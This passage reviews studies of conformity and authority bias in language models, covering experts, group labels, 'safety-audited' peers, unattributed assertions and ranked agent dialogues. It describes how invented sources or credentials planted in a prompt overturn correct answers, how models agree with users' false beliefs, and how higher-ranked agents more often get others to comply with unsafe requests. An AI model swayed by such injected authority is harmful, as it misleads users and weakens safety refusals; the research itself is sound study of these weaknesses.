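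For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could also read the probabilities that the model gave to yes and no. On BoolQ, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Under Bayes' rule, *n* independent sources that are each right with probability *q* should shift the log-odds by

*n* × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

Solving for *q* shows that, to justify the shift, an expert would have to be 71% reliable, another model 60% and a friend 56%. These are modest estimates, especially for a domain expert answering a question about a short passage.

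Bajaj and Tiganj call the deference to experts a bias because the experts were no more accurate than chance, but the models had no way to discover that. Each question came in a fresh prompt with no record of the experts' past accuracy, and nine real experts who agree are seldom wrong. The models were right on about 89% of BoolQ questions by themselves. Nine independent sources that agreed on a different answer would be enough to outweigh an answer held with 89% confidence, even if each source was right just 56% of the time. By that standard, the models deferred too little. If the experts tended to make the same errors, the case for deferring would be weaker, though probably not weak enough to justify ignoring them.

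The experiment shows that one unverified word makes a wrong answer much more persuasive. That is a security problem even if trusting experts is sensible, because anyone who can write to the prompt can invent experts. However, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) finds that source labels, including one that describes an expert panel, account for the smaller part of harmful revision.

In Bajaj and Tiganj's second experiment, models saw answers from one person and one language model, which always disagreed. The paper reports how often models changed their original answer and what share of those changes went towards the person. For experts, the shares were 91% on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. Changes were rare, at 7% of BoolQ cases, so these high shares do not amount to near-total deference. Each question appeared twice, with the two sources swapping answers, so each source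 opposed the model's original answer half the time. Readers can therefore calculate how often the model switched to each source's answer when that source opposed it.

| Questions | To an expert, with a model on its side | To a model, with an expert on its side | To a friend, with a model on its side | To a model, with a friend on its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 13.0% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
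| StrategyQA | 13.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| ETHICS | 20.6% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 13.8% |

A lone expert was much more persuasive than a lone model, but usually failed to change the answer. A lone friend was less persuasive than a lone model.

### The agent's own group and an outside group

In a September 2026 study, Soffer and colleagues labelled peers by group membership instead of title. They tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks. Each model first answered the questions alone. It then saw each question it had got right again, without its earlier answer, below the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. Every case of conformity in this study is therefore a harmful revision.

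With no labels, the models conformed in 13.3% of cases. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed in about 7% of cases, and the two smallest in about 28%. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and put a group label after each peer's name. One pair of labels was arbitrary, "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Another was "AI assistant" and "human participant", and a third contrasted the model's own family with GPT models.

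| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the outside group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant and human participant | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The increase for the model's own group is small, and for model families it is not statistically significant. The decrease for outsiders is larger and better supported, except when the outsiders are human. Soffer and colleagues compare these figures with a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, in which people conformed to their own group 58% of the time and to an outside group 8% of the time.

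Under Bayes' rule, a group's colour should carry no weight, yet the colour labels produced the biggest gap of the three. The models may have taken the two coloured groups for rival teams, as a human reader might. Ignoring outsiders was also correct in this experiment, because the majority was always wrong. Soffer and colleagues did not test correct majorities on questions the models had answered wrongly, so their results do not show whether the same labels would make a model reject a good correction.

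Labels also changed the effect of a lone dissenter. When one of the seven peers gave the right answer and nobody had a label, conformity rose only from 13.3% to 14.1%. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter from outside it, conformity rose to 21.4%. A human dissenter among six wrong AI assistants raised it from 17.4% to 20.0%. That last difference is only just significant, and the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons, but it suggests that a human reviewer who disagrees with a group of agents could make a model more likely to conform to the group.

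### "Human expert" and "human participant"

These results seem to conflict. Bajaj and Tiganj conclude that models give more weight to human experts than to other models, but Soffer and colleagues found that the models they tested followed wrong AI assistants more often than wrong humans.

However, "human participant" only identifies the answerer as human, while "domain expert" describes what that person knows. The sample prompts in Bajaj and Tiganj's paper don't contain the word "human". The friends in that study were presumably human too, but they had no more influence than other models in the first experiment and less in the second. Both studies are therefore consistent with a simple explanation, that models give extra weight to expertise but not to being human.

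Other differences between the studies could contribute. In Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts, the user reported the advice, which may lend it some of the user's authority. Soffer and colleagues instead listed the answers of strangers and described the AI assistants as "like you". The two studies also had no models in common. A direct test would use one prompt and vary both whether the adviser is a human or an AI system and whether it is described as expert or ordinary. Neither study included an AI system described as an expert.

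Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why models did not discount human outsiders as they did others. Training may have taught models to take human input seriously, or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human. The second explanation is simpler. If models already assumed the participants in the 13.3% baseline were human, labelling them as human should change little, and the fall to 11.8% was too small to distinguish from chance.

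### Peers labelled as safe

Soffer and colleagues also tried labels that sound like credentials. In one version they called the peers "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems, and in the other they called them "safety-audited" or "unaudited" agents. They told the model that it had the same credential, told it that it lacked the credential, or said nothing about its status. The table averages the two versions.

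| What the model was told about itself | Wrong majority with the credential | Wrong majority without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The first row is the clearest test of the credential's effect, because the model has no group of its own there. The credential alone raised conformity about 6 points above the 13.3% baseline, and its absence lowered conformity to 7 points below. Telling the model that it shared the credential widened the gap, so group membership also had some effect.

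A dissenter without the credential increased conformity. When six credentialed peers were wrong and one uncredentialed peer was right, conformity rose to 28.6% for a model told nothing about itself and to 35.8% for a model told that it had the credential. The second figure is the highest average in the study.

Soffer and colleagues conclude that the credential outweighs group membership when the two conflict, but this depends on how the credential is worded. Models told that they were unaudited still followed audited majorities 22.9% of the time. Models told that they were unaligned followed aligned majorities only 14.9% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. These rates, like the others from the study, come from models answering without written reasoning. Most of the group effects shrank when the researchers asked for written reasoning.

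A safety audit is poor evidence about who can answer a science question. There is some reason to discount an "unaligned" system, since it might mislead on purpose, but an "unaudited" one may be just as accurate as its audited peers. Information about accuracy would be more relevant, and some models do respond to it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found that a peer's stated track record shifted all three models' preferences more than its professional status did. This ordering is consistent with Bayes' rule if the track record is real, but an agent that sees only text can't check an invented accuracy figure any better than an invented job title.

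## Experiments that separate the speaker from the statement

Most conformity prompts name a speaker, such as a team leader called Jack, and state an answer, such as option C. If the model then changes its own answer, the cause could be the speaker or the statement itself. Researchers can easily separate the two with a language model by deleting the speaker and keeping the statement, because a sentence in a prompt doesn't need an author.

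Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu separated the speaker from the statement in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (July 2026). In their no-source condition, the prompt asserts the same answer the same number of times but attributes it to nobody.

### The same answer with no speaker

Hu and Qu reused the 2,500 questions and four open models from 2024 in Qu and colleagues' study of titles, and added two smaller versions of Qwen2.5. Each model answered a question, read a block of six lines and answered again. All six lines gave the same answer, the wrong option to which the model had assigned the highest probability.

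In the no-source condition, each line read "The answer is X", under a heading that described the lines only as text that had appeared before the final answer. Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people, to named peers with a more conversational style, or to a panel of expert professors. Two baselines contained no answer. One was a request to double-check, and the other was a set of six neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully. The researchers also ran every version with lines that gave the right answer.

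| Text before the second answer | Harmful revision when the lines are wrong | Beneficial revision when the lines are right |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| No source | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered persons | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The unattributed lines overturned two thirds of the models' correct answers. Lines attributed to numbered people were less persuasive, and only those attributed to the expert panel were clearly more persuasive than the unattributed ones. Correct answers were about as persuasive as wrong ones.

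The effects differed between models in ways the averages don't show. The "Person" label lowered harmful revision in Mistral-7B and all three Qwen models, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%. The label raised the rate by 6.5 points in Gemma-2-9B and 9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The panel's advantage over no source ranged from under 2 points in the smallest Qwen model to 30 in Llama-3.1-8B.

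The size of the expert effect also depends on the comparison. The rate with the expert panel is 13 points higher than with no source, but 22 points higher than with numbered persons. Studies of titles usually compare a titled peer with an untitled one, so the 22-point difference is more comparable to their results, although here all six speakers were experts.

The exact wording of the lines hardly mattered. Six different phrasings of the same wrong answer produced 65.9%. A wrong option picked at random, rather than the one the model favored, produced 60.7%. An option that didn't exist, such as E in a four-choice question, produced only 15.2%, so the effect depends largely on the answer being one of the listed choices.

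In a further test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, repetition didn't increase the effect, although Hu and Qu often describe the cause as a repeated answer. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines overturned 74.7%. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one to 67.2% for two, but six speakers didn't raise it further (62.7%).

Part of the 66.5% may not be persuasion, because added text seems to make these small models change their answers whatever its content. When all six unattributed lines confirmed a correct answer that the model had already given, the model still changed it 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% after a request to double-check. Persuasion must still account for much of the effect, because in the harmful revisions the probability of the asserted option rose by an average of 0.79 from a starting point of 0.06.

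The unattributed lines still changed between 52% and 70% of the answers to which a model had assigned a probability above 99%. If those probabilities were accurate, only a source that was right more than 99% of the time could have justified the switch.

### Expert panels, references and verified sources

The word "Expert" had little effect by itself. For answers to which the models had given less than 90% probability, putting "Expert 1", "Expert 2" and so on before the lines raised harmful revision by 1.9 points. Adding the sentence that introduced a panel of expert professors raised it by another 8.8 points.

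Non-human sources also led to harmful revisions. When the lines were attributed to a "retrieved reference", the harmful revision rate was 80.4%, about the same as with the expert panel. It was 74.8% for an unknown webpage and 67.7% even for a corrupted log. In a tighter comparison on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and Qu kept six identical lines and changed only a short clause naming their source.

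| Stated origin of the six lines | Harmful revision |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| A person | 91.5% |
| A database | 85.3% |
| An expert | 98.7% |
| A retrieved reference | 98.9% |
| An unrelated random string | 52.0% |

The last row shows that the models took some account of what the text was supposed to be, but not nearly enough. An unrelated random string should carry no weight, yet it overturned half of the correct answers. The same two models changed only 7.5% of correct answers when simply asked to double-check.

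The panel's advantage over no source shrank to 2.1 points when the researchers hid the answer options and the models replied in their own words. Harmful revision with no source was 75.4% in this test, but that was only 26.5 points above the rate for a plain request to double-check, so it is weaker support for the main finding than it looks. The models lost about 49% of their correct answers without reading any assertion, so either they are very unstable when answering freely, or the language model that marked the replies misjudged many of them.

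A stated source can matter more than these results suggest. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. In seven of the eight, a single sentence attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. Kumar and Chopra then kept the wrong answer fixed in the open models and varied how authoritative the source sounded. A hedged suggestion was always the least persuasive and a verified source the most.

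Kumar and Chopra did not test the statement without a source. Their neutral prompt asserted nothing, so the 45% to 88% result combines the effects of the statement and its source. Comparing the wordings comes closer to isolating the source's effect, but a hedged suggestion is also a weaker statement than a flat assertion. They would need to add a condition with only "The answer is X" to measure the verified source's effect.

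### Status against track record

In a study published in October 2026, Batra and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, changing only how the prompt described the speaker. The prompt showed the receiving agent its own earlier argument for one answer and a peer's argument for another. It described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions, except in one version that gave no description.

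The researchers measured the change in the log-odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. An increase of one logit, the unit of log-odds, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor record | Professor with a poor record instead of no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.08 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.01 | +0.88 | −0.99 |
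| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.79 | +1.91 | −0.97 |

A shift of 0.79 logits raises the chance that an evenly divided agent chooses the peer's answer from 50% to 69%, and a shift of 1.91 raises it to 87%. The track record mattered more than the title in every model, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer the agent knew nothing about. In Llama-3.1-8B, a professor with a poor record had 0.38 logits less influence than an ordinary person with an equally poor one.

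Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how large the record effect should be. The prompts gave no figures, but suppose a peer with a strong record is right 80% of the time on two-option questions and one with a poor record 40%. The odds on the peer's answer should then be 6 times higher with the strong record, a difference of 1.79 logits. The effect in Gemma-4-E4B was close to that, while the effect in the other two models was much smaller.

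The comparison between title and record slightly favours the record, because the record varied from poor to strong while the title varied only from neutral ("ordinary") to good ("professor"). The record also referred to questions like the one at hand. The size of the gap therefore depends on the descriptions chosen. The experiment does show that these models can put information about accuracy ahead of rank when the prompt supplies both.

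A model can encode a speaker's title internally even when the title has little effect on its response. In Qwen3.5-9B, the title had little effect, but a simple measurement of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, separated professors from ordinary people fairly well.

Presenting a peer's response, word for word, as the agent's own earlier response had a bigger effect than the professorship in all three models. Batra and colleagues found that this relabelling shifted the odds towards the response by 0.75 logits in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 in Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the text to another place in the prompt changed the odds by less than 0.04 logits. The agents were all copies of one model, so the label carried no information about which response was more likely to be right. Attribution clearly influences these models, although many answers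 also change without it.

### Changes that happen without any peer

An agent may also change its answer merely because it has to answer again, without a speaker or a statement to influence it. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents first answered MMLU-Pro questions alone, and the researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. For each pair, the agent answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its original answer. It reconsidered alone in one run, saw its peers' answers in another, and saw both their answers and their reasons in the third.

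The table lists each case under the weakest influence that changed the answer. In the two rows with peers, the new answer also had to match a peer's answer.

| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasons | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |

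In another 1,687 cases the answer never changed, and the remaining 143 fit none of these patterns. Reconsideration alone accounts for more changes than the peers' answers and reasons combined. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% adopted an answer a peer gave without reasons.

These categories are imprecise. An agent that changed its answer when alone counts as a case of reconsideration even if its peers would have persuaded it anyway, which understates their influence. Chance can overstate it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o the same graduate-level science questions three times with identical prompts, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed, so some of the 960 agents that seemed to follow a peer may have changed their answers by chance.

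The share of answers that a model changes with no peers present also varies widely between models. On the questions where their agents disagreed, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. A flip rate of 50% with peers would suggest strong peer influence in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it would be lower than Qwen3-Plus's rate without peers. The share also depends on the instruction. On the science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

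Hao and colleagues call the 960 cases "strict conformity", but their control removes both the peers and the peers' answers, so it can't show whether the agents were following their peers or just responding to the answers in the prompt. Hu and Qu's results suggest that in many of these cases the agent would have changed its answer after reading the same answers with no names attached, although nobody has tested this on these questions.

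Among agents that started wrong and had at least one right peer, about 33% adopted the right answer, while about 24% of agents that started right adopted a wrong one. These figures, which adjust for how many peers shared the agent's original answer, are more encouraging than Qu and colleagues' conclusion that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The researchers excluded wrong agents with no right peer because those agents had no chance of a correction. Such agents made up 49% of those that kept a wrong answer when alone.

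### Reasons, and how early an answer changes

A peer's reasons, even bad ones, can persuade an agent when the answer alone does not. Hao and colleagues tested agents with a single wrong peer on questions that easily misled GPT-4o. Replacing the peer's bare assertion of correctness with generic text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing raised GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong answer from 64.8% to 78.2%. The same change lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate from 23.8% to 11.8% and hardly affected Qwen3-Plus's. Plausible but false reasoning about the actual question produced the highest rates in all three models, at 87.0% for GPT-4o, 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus.

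Batra and colleagues split real peer messages into their parts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the final answer alone shifted the odds by 0.59 logits, while the reasoning without the final line shifted them by 1.31. The reasoning usually reveals the answer, so the second figure doesn't measure the effect of the argument alone.

Batra and colleagues tested whether agents work through reasons before changing their answers, as one might expect if reasons persuade them. From discussions among three copies of a model, they took the responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut each one off before the first word of reasoning, and forced the agent to choose at once. The forced choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. When agents had changed their answers without seeing any peers, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

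In roughly half or more of the changes that followed a peer's message, the new answer could be read before the agent had written anything, so its written reasoning is a poor guide to what changed its answer. But the early choice wasn't final. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B reasoning that it had written for an unrelated question and then forced it to choose, the gap between agents with and without peers fell from 43 points to less than 5. Neutral filler of the same length as the agent's own reasoning had almost no effect.

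### Evidence or social pressure

Researchers disagree about whether these changes occur because models treat any assertion in the prompt as evidence, often giving it far too much weight, or because they yield to social pressure itself. The two explanations correspond to what Deutsch and Gerard called informational and normative influence.

Hu and Qu favor the evidence reading. Neither an unattributed line nor a retrieved reference comes with a speaker whom the model could please by agreeing. A reasonable objection is that a model may treat an unattributed "The answer is X" as the user's own view and agree in order to please the user. Chat models receive most of their text from users, and training rewards them for responses that users like.

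Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this possibility on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The prompts included a user's false belief about a question the models could answer correctly. Some prompts said the user would see the reply and might respond, while others said only a private grader would see it. The false belief was about equally persuasive in both cases. To check that the models could use this information, the study included a side task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would see the reply.

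The same study found that wrong answers from experts, textbooks and lookup tools persuaded the models far more often than the user's own opinion did. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. All of this fits the evidence reading. But the prompts in the private-grader test always included a statement that only factual correctness counted, which may have removed any reason to please the user. The study also concerned users and outside sources rather than fellow agents.

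The best evidence for social pressure comes from Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They used a decision with no right answer, so that peers' opinions would carry little factual information. The model played one of 20 participants in a meeting, voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it preferred one fruit and that several colleagues preferred the other. They then added one sentence telling it either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote.

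A public ballot increased conformity in four of the six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. It had little effect on GPT-5.1 and no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Telling the models that the vote would count in their performance review increased conformity in all of them except Llama 3.1 8B, with a sharp rise in GPT-5.1. Telling them that the same colleagues would keep working together increased conformity in four models.

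The evidence reading doesn't easily explain these results, because making a ballot public doesn't make colleagues better judges of fruit. But the results don't show that a model wants approval. Going along with colleagues over a table decoration is ordinary courtesy, and a model playing a participant in a meeting may produce what a person would do there. The sentence about a performance review also suggests that some votes are better than others, and the colleagues' preference is the only clue to which votes those are.

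The sample of prompts is also small, with only one sentence per condition. Five of the models ran with their randomness setting at or near zero, where repeated runs give almost the same output. The 120 repetitions of each prompt therefore provide little evidence about whether another wording would have worked.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested much newer models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose among two of the candidate words and two fillers, with and without a report that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

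| Word backed by ten participants, against the model's favorite | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
|---|---|
| Another word that the model often wrote | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favorite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

One sentence described a student's feeling on seeing trigonometry problems in an exam. GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when it answered alone, but it chose "anxiety" 68% of the time when ten participants did. It never chose "excitement", no matter how many participants chose it.

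Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe shifts towards words that the model never wrote as closer to normative influence. That interpretation seems too strong, since "anxiety" is a good answer in its own right. The zero in the last row is more informative because it shows that these models followed the group only to answers that made some sense, whereas Asch's subjects sometimes agreed with a group that was visibly wrong. One would expect this from an agent that combines the group's answer with its own judgement. The study used only ten sentences and had no version without speakers, so it can't show whether the participants mattered or whether a bare list of answers would have had the same effect.

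Comparing models' behavior with Bayes' rule doesn't resolve the dispute. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* reports that models give advisers more weight than Bayes' rule warrants, but an agent that merely overrated the advisers' accuracy would do the same.

Shapira and colleagues deleted 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, choosing weights that supported agreement with users' false claims. The models also became less responsive to experts and references, even when those sources were right. Kumar and Chopra found a clearer separation between deference to users and deference to cited sources in Qwen3.5-27B. Suppressing the activation pattern linked to a cited source reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Suppressing the pattern linked to users reduced agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with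 a wrong user by 42. The two findings are compatible if the mechanisms partly overlap, but neither shows whether a mechanism responds to evidence or favors answers likely to win approval.

Bito and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 70B changed internally when a ballot became public and when peers had inspected the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in the model's early layers, but any two unrelated sentences might do the same, and the comparison has no control for that. Models' own explanations are no more helpful. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify harmful revisions that followed unattributed lines, 95% of the replies gave reasons about the subject matter, and only 1.4% acknowledged reconsidering.

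None of these studies varies both the speaker and the social stakes on questions with right answers. A more decisive experiment would attribute the same wrong answer either to colleagues or to nobody, and make the agent's reply either public or private. If colleagues' answers influence models only as evidence, privacy should make no difference. If social pressure also influences them, agents should adopt the colleagues' answer more often when replying publicly, but not the unattributed answer.

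## Conversations between agents of unequal rank

Unlike scripted peers, agents in a live conversation can argue back or concede, so a title can change what its holder says as well as how the other agent responds. Choi and colleagues studied such conversations with GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and DeepSeek R1 (January 2025).

The experiments used ChatEval, a framework in which agents discuss and score pieces of writing. A "General Public" agent and an agent with one of nine titles, both running on the same model, discussed which of two texts was better. The discussions covered 80 pairs of texts from the FairEval collection and 60 from Topical-Chat. Each discussion lasted 12 turns, and the General Public agent always spoke first.

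Choi and colleagues gave each role the same prompt except for the role name, so the judge, like every other role, was described as "interested in the story and looking for updates on the investigation".

### How the study measures agreement

At certain turns, the software asked an agent to score both texts out of ten. The higher score counted as the agent's choice, and equal scores as a tie. Neither agent saw the other's scores. The researchers recorded the titled agent's choice only once, after its first message at turn 2. They recorded the General Public agent's choice at turn 1, before the titled agent had written anything, and again at turns 4, 8 and 12. Agreement at turn *t* is

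*A*ₜ is the share of text pairs on which the General Public agent's choice at turn *t* matches the titled agent's choice at turn 2.

They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

(*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Choi and colleagues define authority bias as a rise in agreement above its level at turn 1.

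In a free discussion, a model with a different title may also write different arguments. For a second experiment, the researchers therefore took discussions between two General Public agents and changed only the second speaker's title. They then collected scores as before.

### Expert titles and formal titles

Choi and colleagues conclude that expert titles such as specialist and referent titles such as mentor have more influence than legitimate titles such as judge. The table shows the average rise in agreement from turn 1 to turn 4, in percentage points. Agreement changed little after turn 4.

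| Discussions | Legitimate | Referent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.7 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Free, GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| Free, DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Free, DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| Fixed, GPT-4o, FairEval | 5.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Fixed, GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | −0.6 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| Fixed, DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.8 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
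| Fixed, DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each role. Two of GPT-4o's published rows for the fixed dialogues contain errors. The judge's row has a misplaced decimal point, and management's row partly repeats the leader's figures. Both can be corrected from the paper's other figures. For the first row, the paper's text gives slightly different averages of 2.8, 7.5 and 7.2.

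Choi and colleagues suggest that knowledge and trust may be more persuasive than formal position when the task is to judge quality, as research on people has found. They say this needs more study. However, legitimate titles clearly had the smallest effect in only four of the eight rows, and they had the largest effect in DeepSeek R1's discussions of Topical-Chat.

The judge also lowers the first row's figures for a reason unrelated to persuasion. GPT-4o's judge scored a tie in 12% of those discussions, while agents with the other eight titles did so in 24% to 30%. When the judge chose a text, the General Public agent had already made the same choice 95.8% of the time, so agreement had almost no room to rise. The samples are also small, and the gap between legitimate and referent titles in that row amounts to 16 discussions out of 240.

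### Two untitled agents also converge

Agreement rises even when neither agent has a title. In the original GPT-4o discussions of FairEval texts, the two General Public agents agreed on 91.3% of pairs at turn 1 and 98.8% at turn 4. The study's definition would count this rise as authority bias, although both agents are members of the public. A study can show that a title matters only if agreement rises more with the title than without it. The table shows this comparison for the fixed dialogues, averaged across all nine titles.

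| Model and texts | Untitled, turn 1 | Untitled, turn 4 | Titled, turn 1 | Titled, turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 91.3% | 98.8% | 65.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 71.7% | 75.0% | 53.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 93.8% | 98.8% | 84.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 86.7% | 91.7% | 88.0% | 97.0% |

With GPT-4o on FairEval, agreement rose less with titles (5.4 points) than without them (7.5 points). In the other three rows it rose more with titles, by 4 to 9 points. The last row is the best evidence that a title makes the other agent more likely to agree, because titled and untitled pairs started at about the same level and the titled pairs ended higher, by about three of the 60 pairs of texts.

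### Do titled agents hold their position?

Choi and colleagues focused more on the starting levels, which were usually lower with titles. They reason that an untitled second speaker goes along with the first, while a titled one keeps its own view. On this account, titled agents have influence mainly because they don't change their views and untitled agents readily do, without any special deference to the title.

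The dialogue was fixed, and the first agent made its turn-1 choice before the titled agent's first message. The lower starting agreement therefore probably comes from the titled agent's own scores, which would mean that a title changed how a model scored two texts after reading the same words.

However, much of the change was a move to ties. Here are the GPT-4o results for the fixed FairEval dialogues again, split by what the titled agent did at turn 2.

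| Second speaker | Agreement at turn 1 | Agreement at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Untitled, all cases | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| Titled, chose a text (70% of cases) | 86.8% | 98.8% |
| Titled, scored a tie (30% of cases) | 13.6% | 3.3% |

When the titled agent chose a text, starting agreement was only about 4 points lower than with an untitled agent, and agreement at turn 4 was identical. The comparison is approximate because the paper doesn't give the share of ties for untitled second speakers, but most of the gap in starting agreement seems to come from titled agents that scored a tie instead of choosing a text. DeepSeek R1 almost never scored ties in the free discussions. With fixed dialogue, its starting agreement was 10 points lower with titles on FairEval and no lower on Topical-Chat.

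Ties also affect the rise in agreement. On Topical-Chat, when GPT-4o's titled agent scored a tie, the General Public agent also scored a tie in 59% of cases at turn 1 but in only 5% at turn 4. Choi and colleagues take results like this to mean that a neutral authority has no influence. A simpler reading is that the General Public agent became more decisive during the discussion, which would also raise its agreement with any titled agent that had picked the same text, whether or not the title mattered.

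The bigger problem is that neither experiment shows a titled agent keeping its position. The researchers recorded its choice only at turn 2, so a judge that changed sides at turn 6 would look the same as one that never did. In the fixed dialogues, the titled agent didn't write the messages under its name. Recording both agents' choices after every turn would show which one changes sides. The fixed dialogues could also be used to measure more directly how often the General Public agent's final choice differs when the same words appear under a different title, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

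### Agreement without a right answer

Choi and colleagues deliberately chose a task that seldom has an agreed right answer. On a factual question, two agents might agree because both recognize the correct answer, and this could be mistaken for deference.

Because of this choice, the study can't show whether following the titled agent did any harm. A General Public agent that adopts the specialist's choice may have noticed a flaw it had earlier missed, or it may have dropped a better judgement. Harmful and beneficial revision can't be defined here, and neither can the accuracy that would justify deferring under Bayes' rule. Comparing the final choices with human readers' preferences would be a partial substitute.

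The design doesn't fully rule out ordinary convergence either. Two copies of one model that read the same texts and arguments will often reach the same view, as the untitled pairs did.

### Persuasion up and down a hierarchy

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave the two agents roles of unequal rank. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or bishop and priest, and added a short persona to each role. Human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the persona pairs they checked.

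For the persuasion test, the researchers kept the 11 role pairs that matched a topic in a collection of persuasive dialogues. Each conversation opened with an argument and an objection to it, both taken from that collection, and the agents then continued for up to 15 turns. The persuader was the higher-ranked agent in one condition and the lower-ranked agent in the other. GPT-5 then judged whether the other agent had been persuaded.

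A separate test used a benchmark of unsafe requests that models should refuse. One agent made each request, again from the higher or the lower rank, and GPT-5 judged whether the other complied. The table shows how often the persuader or requester succeeded.

| Model | Persuasion, from lower rank | Persuasion, from higher rank | Compliance, from lower rank | Compliance, from higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
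| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
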